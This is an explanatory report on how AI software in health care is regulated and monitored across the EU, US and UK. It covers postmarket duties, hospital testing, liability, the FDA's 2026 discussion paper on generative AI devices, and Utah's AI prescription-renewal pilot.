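| AI Act duties of deployers | Hospitals and other users | National authorities | Begin 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| US transparency rule for predictive tools in health records | Makers of certified record software | The federal health IT office | Repeal takes effect around the end of December 2026 |
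| US rule on discrimination by decision tools | Providers that receive federal health money | HHS Office for Civil Rights | In the code in July 2026, enforcement uncertain |
| NHS clinical safety standards | Suppliers and NHS organisations in England | Mainly NHS buyers, through contracts | In force |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Nobody | Nobody | Voluntary |

### What makers must do

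In the United States, a maker has 30 days to report a death, serious injury or malfunction to the FDA, or five working days if it has to act quickly to protect the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker. These rules work only if someone notices the event. Because the FDA rarely requires a monitoring plan for a 510(k) product, most makers have no specific duty to check whether their software is still as accurate as it was at clearance.

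In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform after deployment. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that many of these devices go through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA asked which measures people use, over what period, and how they combine expert review with automated checks. It also asked what prompts further evaluation, how clinicians' habits affect performance over time, and what obstacles people face. It was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinics.

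Comments on the request closed on 1 December 2025. The request is explicitly neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, so it creates no duty. Four months after comments closed, the FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition, partly because of the limits of postmarket monitoring. Regulators could more easily replace some premarket review with monitoring if there were an accepted way to monitor.

The EU's MDR requires more of makers, who must have a surveillance plan and actively collect data on the device throughout its life. They must update a safety report every year for class IIb and III devices, and at least every two years for class IIa. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health within ten, and a serious threat to public health within two.

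Makers must also report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents. The companion regulation for laboratory tests also requires them to report a significant rise in expected wrong results, compared with the performance they have stated. Individual reports miss this kind of decline in performance. The MDR has no such wording, so the duty is more explicit for software that reads microscope slides of tissue than for software that reads mammograms.

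Great Britain adopted similar deadlines in regulations that took effect on 16 June 2025. The regulations also cover class I devices, whose makers must write a surveillance report and update it at least every three years. The MHRA can therefore ask for a report on self-declared products whose evidence it may never have seen.

### What hospitals and clinicians must do

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. A hospital that deploys a high-risk system must follow the maker's instructions, assign trained, competent staff to oversee it, and ensure that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose. It must monitor the system and, if it finds a serious risk, stop using it and inform the maker and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

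The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for cancer screening, because a missed cancer may come to light more than a year later, when the hospital may lawfully have deleted its log of what the software did. Hospitals that want to investigate missed cancers will have to keep logs for longer.

The AI Act also requires some deployers to assess how a system affects people's fundamental rights. That duty applies to a separate list of uses, which includes triage of emergency patients but not most diagnostic devices.

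US rules on AI in hospitals are getting looser. Since January 2025, makers of certified health record software have had to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The facts include who paid for the tool, the data behind it, its known limits, and how well it performed in validation. Makers have also had to manage the tools' risks. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, removed both duties in a final rule published on 28 October 2026. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December and a few parts on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

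Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, down from the 34 it had proposed, but still repealed the transparency duty. In the proposal, ONC had justified the repeal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The 31 facts were most useful to the committees that choose software, though busy doctors may have ignored them. A committee that wants them will now have to ask for them in its contract.

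The rule never bound hospitals directly. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes certification as voluntary for developers, although hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

A second US rule, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* in the Code of Federal Regulations, does bind health providers. Covered providers must not discriminate through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring any of these, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The HHS Office for Civil Rights says it regulates providers' use of the tools, while other agencies regulate the tools themselves.

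The duty to identify risky tools works for a risk score with a field for race but poorly for image software, because a chest X-ray has no such field even though a model can infer race from the picture. The general ban still covers image software, but a hospital could check every tool's list of inputs without examining the image software itself.

Providers had to comply with the rule by 1 May 2025. The American College of Radiology warned at the time that changed priorities, the removal of online compliance resources and a reorganisation of the health department had made future enforcement less clear. The part of the code that contains the rule was still in place in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024).

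In England, two NHS standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the supplier and DCB0160 covers the organisation that installs the product. Both organisations must keep a log of hazards, write a safety case and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer. For software that detects bleeds on head scans, one hazard might be an outage that staff do not notice, leading them to assume that scans without alerts are normal. The standards are mandatory, but no regulator routinely inspects the safety cases.

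In September 2025, two American bodies, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, published joint guidance on the use of AI in health care. The Joint Commission accredits more than 22,000 health care organisations, and the coalition brings together health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends formal governance of AI, protection of patients' data, checks for bias, staff training, quality monitoring after deployment and confidential reporting of safety events. Hospitals do not have to follow it to keep their accreditation, but it carries some weight because they know the Joint Commission could make it a condition of accreditation.

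### How many US hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their record system's supplier. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, which is about 40% and 29% of all the hospitals analysed.

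Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. A poor independent hospital that uses the models supplied with its record system is therefore the least likely to find out that a model works badly for its patients. Many of its patients may also differ from those in the developer's data if the data came from large academic centres.

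*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (ONC, 2025) reports higher figures from the 2024 survey, with 71% of hospitals using predictive AI. Of those, 82% evaluated models for accuracy, 74% evaluated them for bias and 79% monitored them after installation. Small, rural and independent hospitals still lagged. Part of the rise may be real, since the transparency rule was about to take effect and hospitals were setting up AI committees, but the two analyses may also count different activities as evaluation.

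Neither survey shows how good the tests were. A hospital can answer yes whether it ran a study as thorough as the University of Michigan's of Epic's sepsis alert or only looked at a chart from the supplier. The surveys also cover models that schedule appointments or help with billing, and provide little information about image-reading software. Researchers could learn more by asking hospitals how large their last test was and what they changed because of it.

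### The UK call for evidence

The MHRA asked more broadly whether people thought the British rules were good enough. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) summarises 761 responses, from 511 individuals, 238 organisations and a few who did not say which they were. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% disagreed that the framework was sufficient for safety and performance. The form asked separately about five areas, so this figure is not a verdict on the whole framework, though it is sometimes quoted as one. Medical Device Network reports that, on the overall need for change, 50% wanted substantial revision and 21% a complete overhaul.

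Anyone could fill in the online form, and every question was optional. People who were worried about AI or affected by its regulation had more reason to respond, so the 73% figure cannot represent the views of the British public or of doctors. The MHRA describes the document as a summary of views, not a judgement on how well the regulatory system performs.

Comparing the groups is more useful than the totals:

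- Among patients and the public, 77% called the framework too loose or somewhat loose. Among industry respondents, 65% called it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive.
- Professionals leaned towards "loose" (52% against 37%), while the organisations that employ them leaned the other way (38% against 48%).
- On postmarket surveillance, between 61% and 68% of every group thought the rules insufficient.

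The agreement that surveillance is insufficient carries some weight because it includes companies, which have an interest in lighter duties. But a patient who calls surveillance "insufficient" may want stricter monitoring, while a company may want clearer instructions on how to monitor a product that changes every few months.

The written answers also help explain why so few incidents reach regulators. Some respondents did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report problems to the MHRA, covers AI devices. Professionals said workload leads to under-reporting in general.

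People recruited for smaller exercises gave more qualified views. A UK government report on the commission's research describes discussions with 117 people from 31 professional and provider organisations. They said that the health service struggles to record near misses or follow a product's performance over time, and lacks the staff for continuous oversight. After hearing from experts, 75 members of the public in workshops run by the Health Foundation, a charity, wanted close scrutiny of high-risk tools and quicker routes for low-risk ones.

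### Who is liable when the software or the doctor is wrong

Under the Bolam test, an English court will not usually find a clinician negligent if responsible colleagues would have made the same decision, according to Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t*. A later case, Bolitho, added that the colleagues' opinion must stand up to logical analysis. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on harm caused by AI. According to Stevens & Bolton, its main conclusion is that existing law is flexible enough to deal with such cases.

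Suppose software that marks tumours on chest X-rays disagrees with a radiologist about a shadow.

| | Radiologist follows the software | Radiologist overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Software is right | No harm from the decision | The patient may claim that the radiologist ignored a sound warning |
| Software is wrong | The patient may claim that the radiologist relied on it without judgement | No harm from the decision |

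A radiologist who overrides a correct alert is not automatically negligent, because the flagged shadow may have looked like an old scar to most competent readers. The patient also has to prove that the mistake caused harm. If the tumour was already incurable, a claim for the lost chance of a cure would normally fail even if the radiologist was careless.

The harder case is when a radiologist reasonably follows software that turns out to be wrong. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that the defence will argue there was no breach of duty, and that the claim may fail. The experiments on automation bias strengthen this defence, because an expert witness can cite them as evidence that many competent colleagues would have followed the same wrong suggestion.

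The patient could then claim against the maker, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 may not treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical device. A scanner with built-in AI would probably count, but a program that the hospital bought separately might not. An injured patient might therefore have no one to claim against, even if nobody disputes that the software was wrong. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act's definition of a product.

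NHS patients are in a better position than this suggests, because an NHS trust cannot delegate its duty of care. Clyde & Co concludes that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective, though it may recover money from the maker if its contract allows. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, expects patients to sue the treating organisation far more often than the developer. It advises trusts to record which version of a tool was in use, how clinicians considered its output, and why they followed or overrode it.

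Those records could push doctors towards agreeing with the software. If a doctor wrongly overrides an alert, the record shows that they dismissed a warning, whereas wrongly agreeing with an approved product looks like an ordinary mistake. A cautious doctor may therefore accept doubtful alerts and order scans or biopsies that the patient does not need. Hospitals can reduce this pressure by asking doctors for reasons when they accept important alerts as well as when they reject them.

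Doctors can also be criticised for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who refuses, without a logical reason, to use a system that is effective at finding tumours. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, argues that doctors should not automatically be liable for tools that others developed, supplied or introduced. Companies at a roundtable on liability also worried that clinicians could become "liability sinks", although a company benefits if its customers' lawyers settle the matter with the hospital.

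In the call for evidence, 75% of patients and members of the public judged existing liability law unfit for AI, compared with about half of professionals. Most industry respondents (62%) thought the law works in most cases but leaves gaps.

The EU's new product liability directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, patients sue under state law. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally does not protect a maker from such claims, because the FDA has assessed the device's equivalence to an existing one rather than safety itself. In 2008 it held that premarket approval blocks many such claims. Since most diagnostic AI comes through the 510(k) route, its makers have less protection in court than makers of the riskiest devices, which need premarket approval.

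### Local tests, shared centres or monitoring by the maker

Nearly everyone agrees that somebody should keep checking the software after it is sold. Hospitals, shared testing centres and manufacturers could each do it, but they differ in cost and in what they can see.

A hospital that tests a model itself can do so with the patients, scanners and staff the model will be used with, but the work takes time. Lu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* that auditing two models at Stanford took 115 hours over eight to ten months. The main obstacles were poor demographic data and lack of access to data. At that rate, a hospital with 20 models would need about 1,150 hours, well over half a year's work for one full-time specialist, and would have to repeat the audits whenever the models changed. Many rural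 hospitals, unlike Stanford, have no such specialist.

Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure the software's sensitivity precisely. If a hospital sees 20 cancers in a year and the software marks 18, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. That range is too wide to tell an excellent product from a mediocre one.

Shared centres address both problems by pooling cases and reducing repeated work. Thirty hospitals with 20 cancers each could pool 600 cases, which would narrow the confidence interval around a sensitivity of 90% to about 87% to 92%. If 1,000 hospitals each spent the Stanford average of 58 hours on the same product, they would use more than 30 person-years, much of it on the same work. Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of assurance laboratories for the United States in 2024, and the Coalition for Health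 AI took up the idea. In Europe, TEF-Health has a budget of about €60 million over five years to give makers access to test facilities.

However, pooled results can hide a local failure. If 29 hospitals had a sensitivity of 91% and another of the same size had 61%, the average would still be 90%. Results do vary between sites, as they did for Epic's updated sepsis model at four health systems. A laboratory can give a hospital a good estimate of what to expect, but it cannot choose the threshold for that hospital or discover that its old scanner produces unreadable images. Critics also object that the coalition's members include companies and academic centres that develop AI, so the laboratories would need rules to keep testers independent of the products they test.

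Monitoring by the maker costs least per hospital, because one team can watch every installation. The maker also knows when it changed the model, and it could see within days that the share of flagged scans had doubled at one site. But it usually lacks the final diagnosis, so it cannot tell whether the extra flags were right. Hospitals could send it the diagnoses, but many respondents to the British call for evidence feared that surveillance would give companies inappropriate access to patients' records. Makers also have a commercial reason to interpret an ambiguous decline in performance generously.

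A sensible division of duties would give each party the checks it can do well. Shared centres would test accuracy, including in small patient groups, before hospitals buy the software. Makers would rerun a fixed test set after every update and watch for changes in the inputs. Each hospital would set its own threshold, count alerts, and follow up a sample of the patients the software cleared. Follow-up is the most expensive of these tasks, and small hospitals could share staff to do it.

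The division works only if someone links the software's output to the eventual diagnosis. Registries are one way to do this without giving makers the records. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects software results from many sites, along with information from the radiologists' reports. Reports are a weaker standard than biopsies because they do not reveal cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed. From August 2028, the AI Act will require makers of diagnostic devices to collect performance data throughout a system's life, but it does not specify how much of that data hospitals must supply.

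## Generative AI and the proposal to test it like a clinician

Device rules suit software that does one fixed job. A product that looks for bleeding on head scans takes one kind of image and returns a score, so its maker can test it on a few hundred scans and count the errors. A generative AI device generates new output each time, such as a reply to a patient or a draft radiology report, so a few hundred cases cover very little of the inputs it might receive or the outputs it might produce.

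### Why the usual tests fit badly

A patient's answers to 20 yes-or-no questions can combine in more than a million ways, even without counting different wordings. The FDA accepts that the range of inputs and outputs may be "too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

Generative AI can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about chest pain safely 98% of the time. A tester who asks once will probably see a safe answer, but one who asks 20 times has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer. Mistakes can be hard to spot because they read as fluently as correct text. The Norwegian health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, describes an FDA example from 2024 in which software that summarises a consultation adds a diagnosis nobody mentioned.

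Many makers also build on another company's foundation model. They may not know what data it was trained on, so they cannot be sure that the data excluded their test cases. The supplier may also update the model, which could change a cleared medical product without any action by its maker.

### UpDoc, a language model around fixed rules

On 23 December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc's software, which manages insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes. UpDoc announced the clearance in June 2026 and described the product as the first software device with a language model that talks to patients, according to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a commentary by the law firm McGuireWoods. The software is not a diagnostic product, but makers of diagnostic software look to it as a precedent.

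1. A clinician enters a treatment plan, which sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms, by typing, chatting or speaking to the "UpDoc Agent".
3. Fixed rules calculate the next dose from the plan and the reported data. By default, no single change exceeds 20%.
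4. The app gives the patient the new dose or, where the plan requires it, tells them to eat something sweet, call the clinician or get urgent care. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

The software therefore gets its facts from the conversation and applies the rules to them. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) argues that the main danger in such a design is a wrong fact reaching the rules, not an invented dose. For example, if a patient reports a glucose of 115 and the software records 150, a rule with a target of 80 to 130 may raise a dose that was right. The 20% limit would keep a 20-unit dose from rising above 24 units, which would reduce the harm but not remove it.

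The public record does not show how often such errors happen. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists software tests and a study of whether people could use the product safely, but no clinical study. UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, a dose calculator that has patients type in their readings. The clearance includes a change control plan that lets UpDoc add ways of entering data as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

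Neither the clearance letter nor the decision summary mentions a language model. Innolitics relies on 2024 press reports that the company used several, including GPT-4. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. Both claims could be true if the agency does not count a model that only collects data. Either way, UpDoc is a weak precedent for software in which the model itself proposes the diagnosis. Companies are developing such products, and the FDA has given its "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up contact with reviewers, to tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports.

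### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published its first general account of how it might regulate such products. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, not guidance or policy. The agency states that it is not announcing even proposed expectations for evidence and has not addressed whether the ideas fall within its legal powers. A maker therefore cannot rely on the paper in an application.

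Firm rules may not come soon. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but the main guidance documents only years later. This time, however, draft guidance is already among the agency's priorities.

The FDA suggests judging risk on two axes. One is what the function does, which ranges from giving information to directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The four examples in the table come from the FDA's discussion paper, as described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

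| Function | What it does | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash | Advises | Limited |
| Tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department | Advises | Severe |
| Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower than for the stroke example |
| Starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke | Acts alone | Severe |

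The chest pain example shows why the FDA wants both axes. The software only gives advice, but a patient who stays at home with a heart attack may die. The FDA would not consider the advice less directive if the software added "talk to your doctor". Functions for patients may count as riskier than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to check the output. The FDA would also look at how a conversation is likely to develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction.

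The axes resemble IMDRF's 2014 grid and leave similar gaps. Covington notes that the FDA does not explain which functions are devices, how positions on the grid relate to classes I, II and III, or how much testing each position would require.

### Ten things to test, with an insulin adviser as the example

Before a product could be sold, the FDA would first expect benchmarking, which means running the finished product through many test cases without involving patients. The paper groups the possible tests into ten elements, and a maker would choose those that fit its product's use and risk.

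A hypothetical app could go further than UpDoc by letting its language model decide how adults with type 2 diabetes should change their long-acting insulin, without following a clinician's rule. The FDA places advice on adjusting insulin high on its grid, so this app would probably need most of the ten. The checks in the table are illustrations.

| Element | A check on the insulin adviser |
|---|---|
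| Recognising emergencies | Does it send a confused, sweating patient for urgent help, without sending every tired patient too? |
| Staying within scope | Does it refuse to advise someone with type 1 diabetes, even after repeated pleading? |
| Expressing uncertainty | Does it refer the patient to a clinician when the readings contradict each other? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it allow for kidney disease, which can make insulin last longer? |
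| Gathering information | Does it ask about missed doses before it recommends a higher one? |
| Handling numbers | Does it get the sums right, and question a reading of 1,150? |
| Communication | Does a patient who reads poorly understand the new dose? |
| Robustness | Does it give the same advice when the patient tells the story in a different order? |
| Performance across groups | Does it work as well for people with strong accents? |
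| Acting through other systems | If it can send prescriptions, does it get approval before a step that it cannot undo? |

The FDA wants makers to set pass marks in advance and to use graders who are independent of both the maker and the model's supplier. A second language model could do the grading if it were also independent of both. This would make it affordable to grade thousands of conversations, though someone would still have to compare a sample of its grades with clinicians' grades.

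Public sets of test questions may have been in the foundation model's training data, and an old set may become so easy that every product passes.

Choosing pass marks is harder than choosing tests. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA does not discuss how makers should work out the design requirements that should determine the pass marks. For the insulin adviser, one such requirement is how many dangerous doses in 10,000 its maker may accept. A team that starts by scoring its product on the available benchmarks has skipped that decision.

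### Five ways to confirm the result with people

Benchmarks cannot show how people will use the product, so the FDA suggests five kinds of clinical confirmation, each more rigorous than the last and with greater patient exposure.

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the insulin adviser would answer real messages and glucose logs from the past. Researchers would not learn how those patients would have replied to its follow-up questions.
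2. In a shadow deployment, it would process current patients' data.
3. Standardised patients are trained actors who play a case. They can test a whole conversation, but an actor knows which symptoms belong in the story. In the British chatbot experiment, real people often left the important ones out.
4. Clinician adjudication has clinicians judge the adviser's output on real cases, with or without knowing where it came from.
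5. In a prospective study, patients would follow the advice, and researchers would record glucose control and episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. Some of these studies would be randomised trials.

The FDA does not think every product needs a prospective study. There is a strong case for one with the insulin adviser, because an overdose can kill within hours and the adviser's safety depends on what patients report. The paper does not settle whether the FDA would require one.

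There is often no single right answer to compare a product's answer with, since two good doctors may change a dose by different amounts. The FDA mentions two possible benchmarks, the consensus of a panel of clinicians and the performance of a median clinician. A product that only just meets the second could be worse than half of all clinicians. Such a product might suit a clinic with no diabetes specialist but would be a poor choice for patients who already have one.

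Once the adviser was on sale, its maker would repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift in the adviser's inputs and performance. The FDA also asks whether supervisory software could do part of this work.

### Confidential files on foundation models, and agents

If the insulin adviser ran on another company's model, the adviser's maker would know little about how that model was built. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary file called a Foundation Model Device Master File. In it, the model's developer would describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates. The FDA would keep the file confidential, and device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive,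 compares it to the files that let the FDA see how a supplier makes gel capsules without revealing the recipe to the drug company.

Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe. The weakness is that filing is voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers, who sell their models to every industry, have "limited incentive to disclose". Device makers may do better to require notice of updates in their contracts, or to pay to stay on a fixed version until they have retested the new one.

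Agents can do more harm than systems that only give advice, because they carry out several steps and use other software. An agent that misreads a glucose log might give bad insulin advice, then change the prescription, order the insulin and cancel the follow-up appointment. The FDA asks whether agents need extra tests and oversight, but does not propose separate rules for them, and some may not be devices.

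### The licensing proposals

According to Innolitics, the FDA drew on three papers: Freyer and colleagues in Nature Medicine (2025), Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum (2026), and a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in JAMA (2026). Eglovitch quotes the FDA's summary, in which two recent papers describe generative AI as too broad, adaptive and opaque for current device rules and propose regulating it by competence. A system would go through something like medical training, pass a licensing examination, practise under supervision and face periodic re-evaluation, with public reporting.

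Medical examiners test students on a wide sample of cases, and supervisors watch new doctors at work. From this they infer how a doctor will handle patients they have not seen. The same reasoning could apply to a language model, with the advantage that evaluators can test it on 10,000 questions overnight and repeat the test after every update.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A doctor who does well in an examination can usually also take a history, but the chatbots in the British experiment did much better on paper than with real people. A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug harms their own patients, while the same error in a widely used model reaches every clinic that uses it at once. Unlike a doctor, a model can also change overnight when its supplier releases a new version.

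The FDA took the testing method from the proposal but not the licence. It would still authorise a particular product for a stated intended use, and the maker would remain responsible for it. Under a true licence, a system could presumably practise across a whole field, as a doctor does, and someone would have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions with competing advice. Commenters included patients, health providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

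Industry broadly likes the proposal's direction. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and exclude software that is not legally a device. The Chamber, whose members include hospital systems, also asks that the rules reflect providers' experience of fitting such tools into clinical work. UpDoc's chief executive praised the paper in an interview with MedTech Dive, while Aidoc's chief executive said that guidance would help but was not critical. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman says that many companies are keeping to functions the FDA does not regulate, since "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

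Clinicians and industry had already disagreed about whether the existing routes are enough. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the trade group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing tools were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University (NYU), told MedTech Dive that hospitals like NYU's examine AI tools closely, but that vendors do not always ensure their products keep working.

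Patient groups have questioned which chatbots should be regulated, an issue the paper does not address. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Better tests for insulin advisers would not help someone who asks a general chatbot outside device law for the same advice.

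Lawyers' doubts are about what happens after a product is sold. Lenz thinks the proposed premarket testing fits existing procedures but the proposed monitoring may need new legal authority. Current quality rules require new testing when a design changes, but a generative product's performance can decline even when its maker has changed nothing. If the FDA lacks the power to order monitoring, relying on monitoring in place of evidence would be unwise.

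### Less certainty before sale, more checking after

The most consequential question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after launch. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours this. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring continues as the model and the patients change. It also argues that the cost of a premarket study can bankrupt a company before it has earned anything.

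Whether the trade is good depends on the kind of error. Suppose the insulin adviser has 50,000 conversations a week and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 200. A test of 300 conversations before sale has a 22% chance of finding no dangerous advice. If the adviser goes on sale, clinicians who review 200 random conversations a week have a 63% chance of catching at least one dangerous answer in the first week and 87% within two. By then, about 500 patients will have received dangerous advice. A benchmark of 3,000 conversations would almost certainly have found the problem before sale, at little cost if software does the grading.

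There is little reason to wait for monitoring to catch errors that testers can simulate. Monitoring is most useful for failures that earlier tests could not include, such as those caused by a supplier's update or by patients who describe their symptoms in unexpected ways.

The trade is also much more attractive for the insulin adviser than for the report drafter, because its errors come to light sooner. A patient on insulin measures their glucose every day, so a run of bad advice shows up within days. A small tumour missing from a drafted X-ray report may stay hidden for a year.

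The FDA has been cautious about relying on monitoring, as when it refused Harrison.ai's petition. Lenz adds that the device centre's guidance has long allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the centre has been reluctant to accept such data in practice. To rely on monitoring safely, the FDA would need to agree with the maker, before launch, on a small first release and on a result that would stop sales. Otherwise it would be trying to withdraw a product that clinics already depended on.

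### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah has already tried something similar outside the FDA's process. In January 2026, the state began a pilot in which Doctronic, an AI service, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions from a list of 192 drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against the company if it kept to a contract with safety and privacy protections. The software does not make the initial diagnosis, but each renewal involves judging that the patient's condition still calls for the drug.

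Under the plan, supervision decreases in stages, somewhat as it does for a new doctor. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that a patient answers questions and pays $4. Doctronic's doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The software then operates on its own, with a clinician involved only when its own rules require it.

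In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made. In 13 of the renewals doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Doctronic's own doctors supplied the early data, and the state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the results.

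Even with no adverse events in 600 renewals, the true rate could still be about 1 in 200. Harm from a renewal can also be slow to appear. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, needs regular blood tests, and Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine who found no public evidence that the system can see a patient's results. Drug Topics (2026) quotes an objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, while the software cannot.

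Doctors in the state had little say in the pilot. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the medical licensing board learned of it from the news, that 11 board members asked the state to halt it, and that none of the five AI specialists who oversee it is a doctor.

Supporters can reply that doctors also renew prescriptions without seeing the patient or a recent blood test. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' records, given the information that prescribers ordinarily have. The state cannot settle that argument with agreement rates. It would need to follow similar patients whose renewals came from the software and from ordinary clinics, and count how many in each group ended up on a drug or dose that a blood test or examination would have changed.
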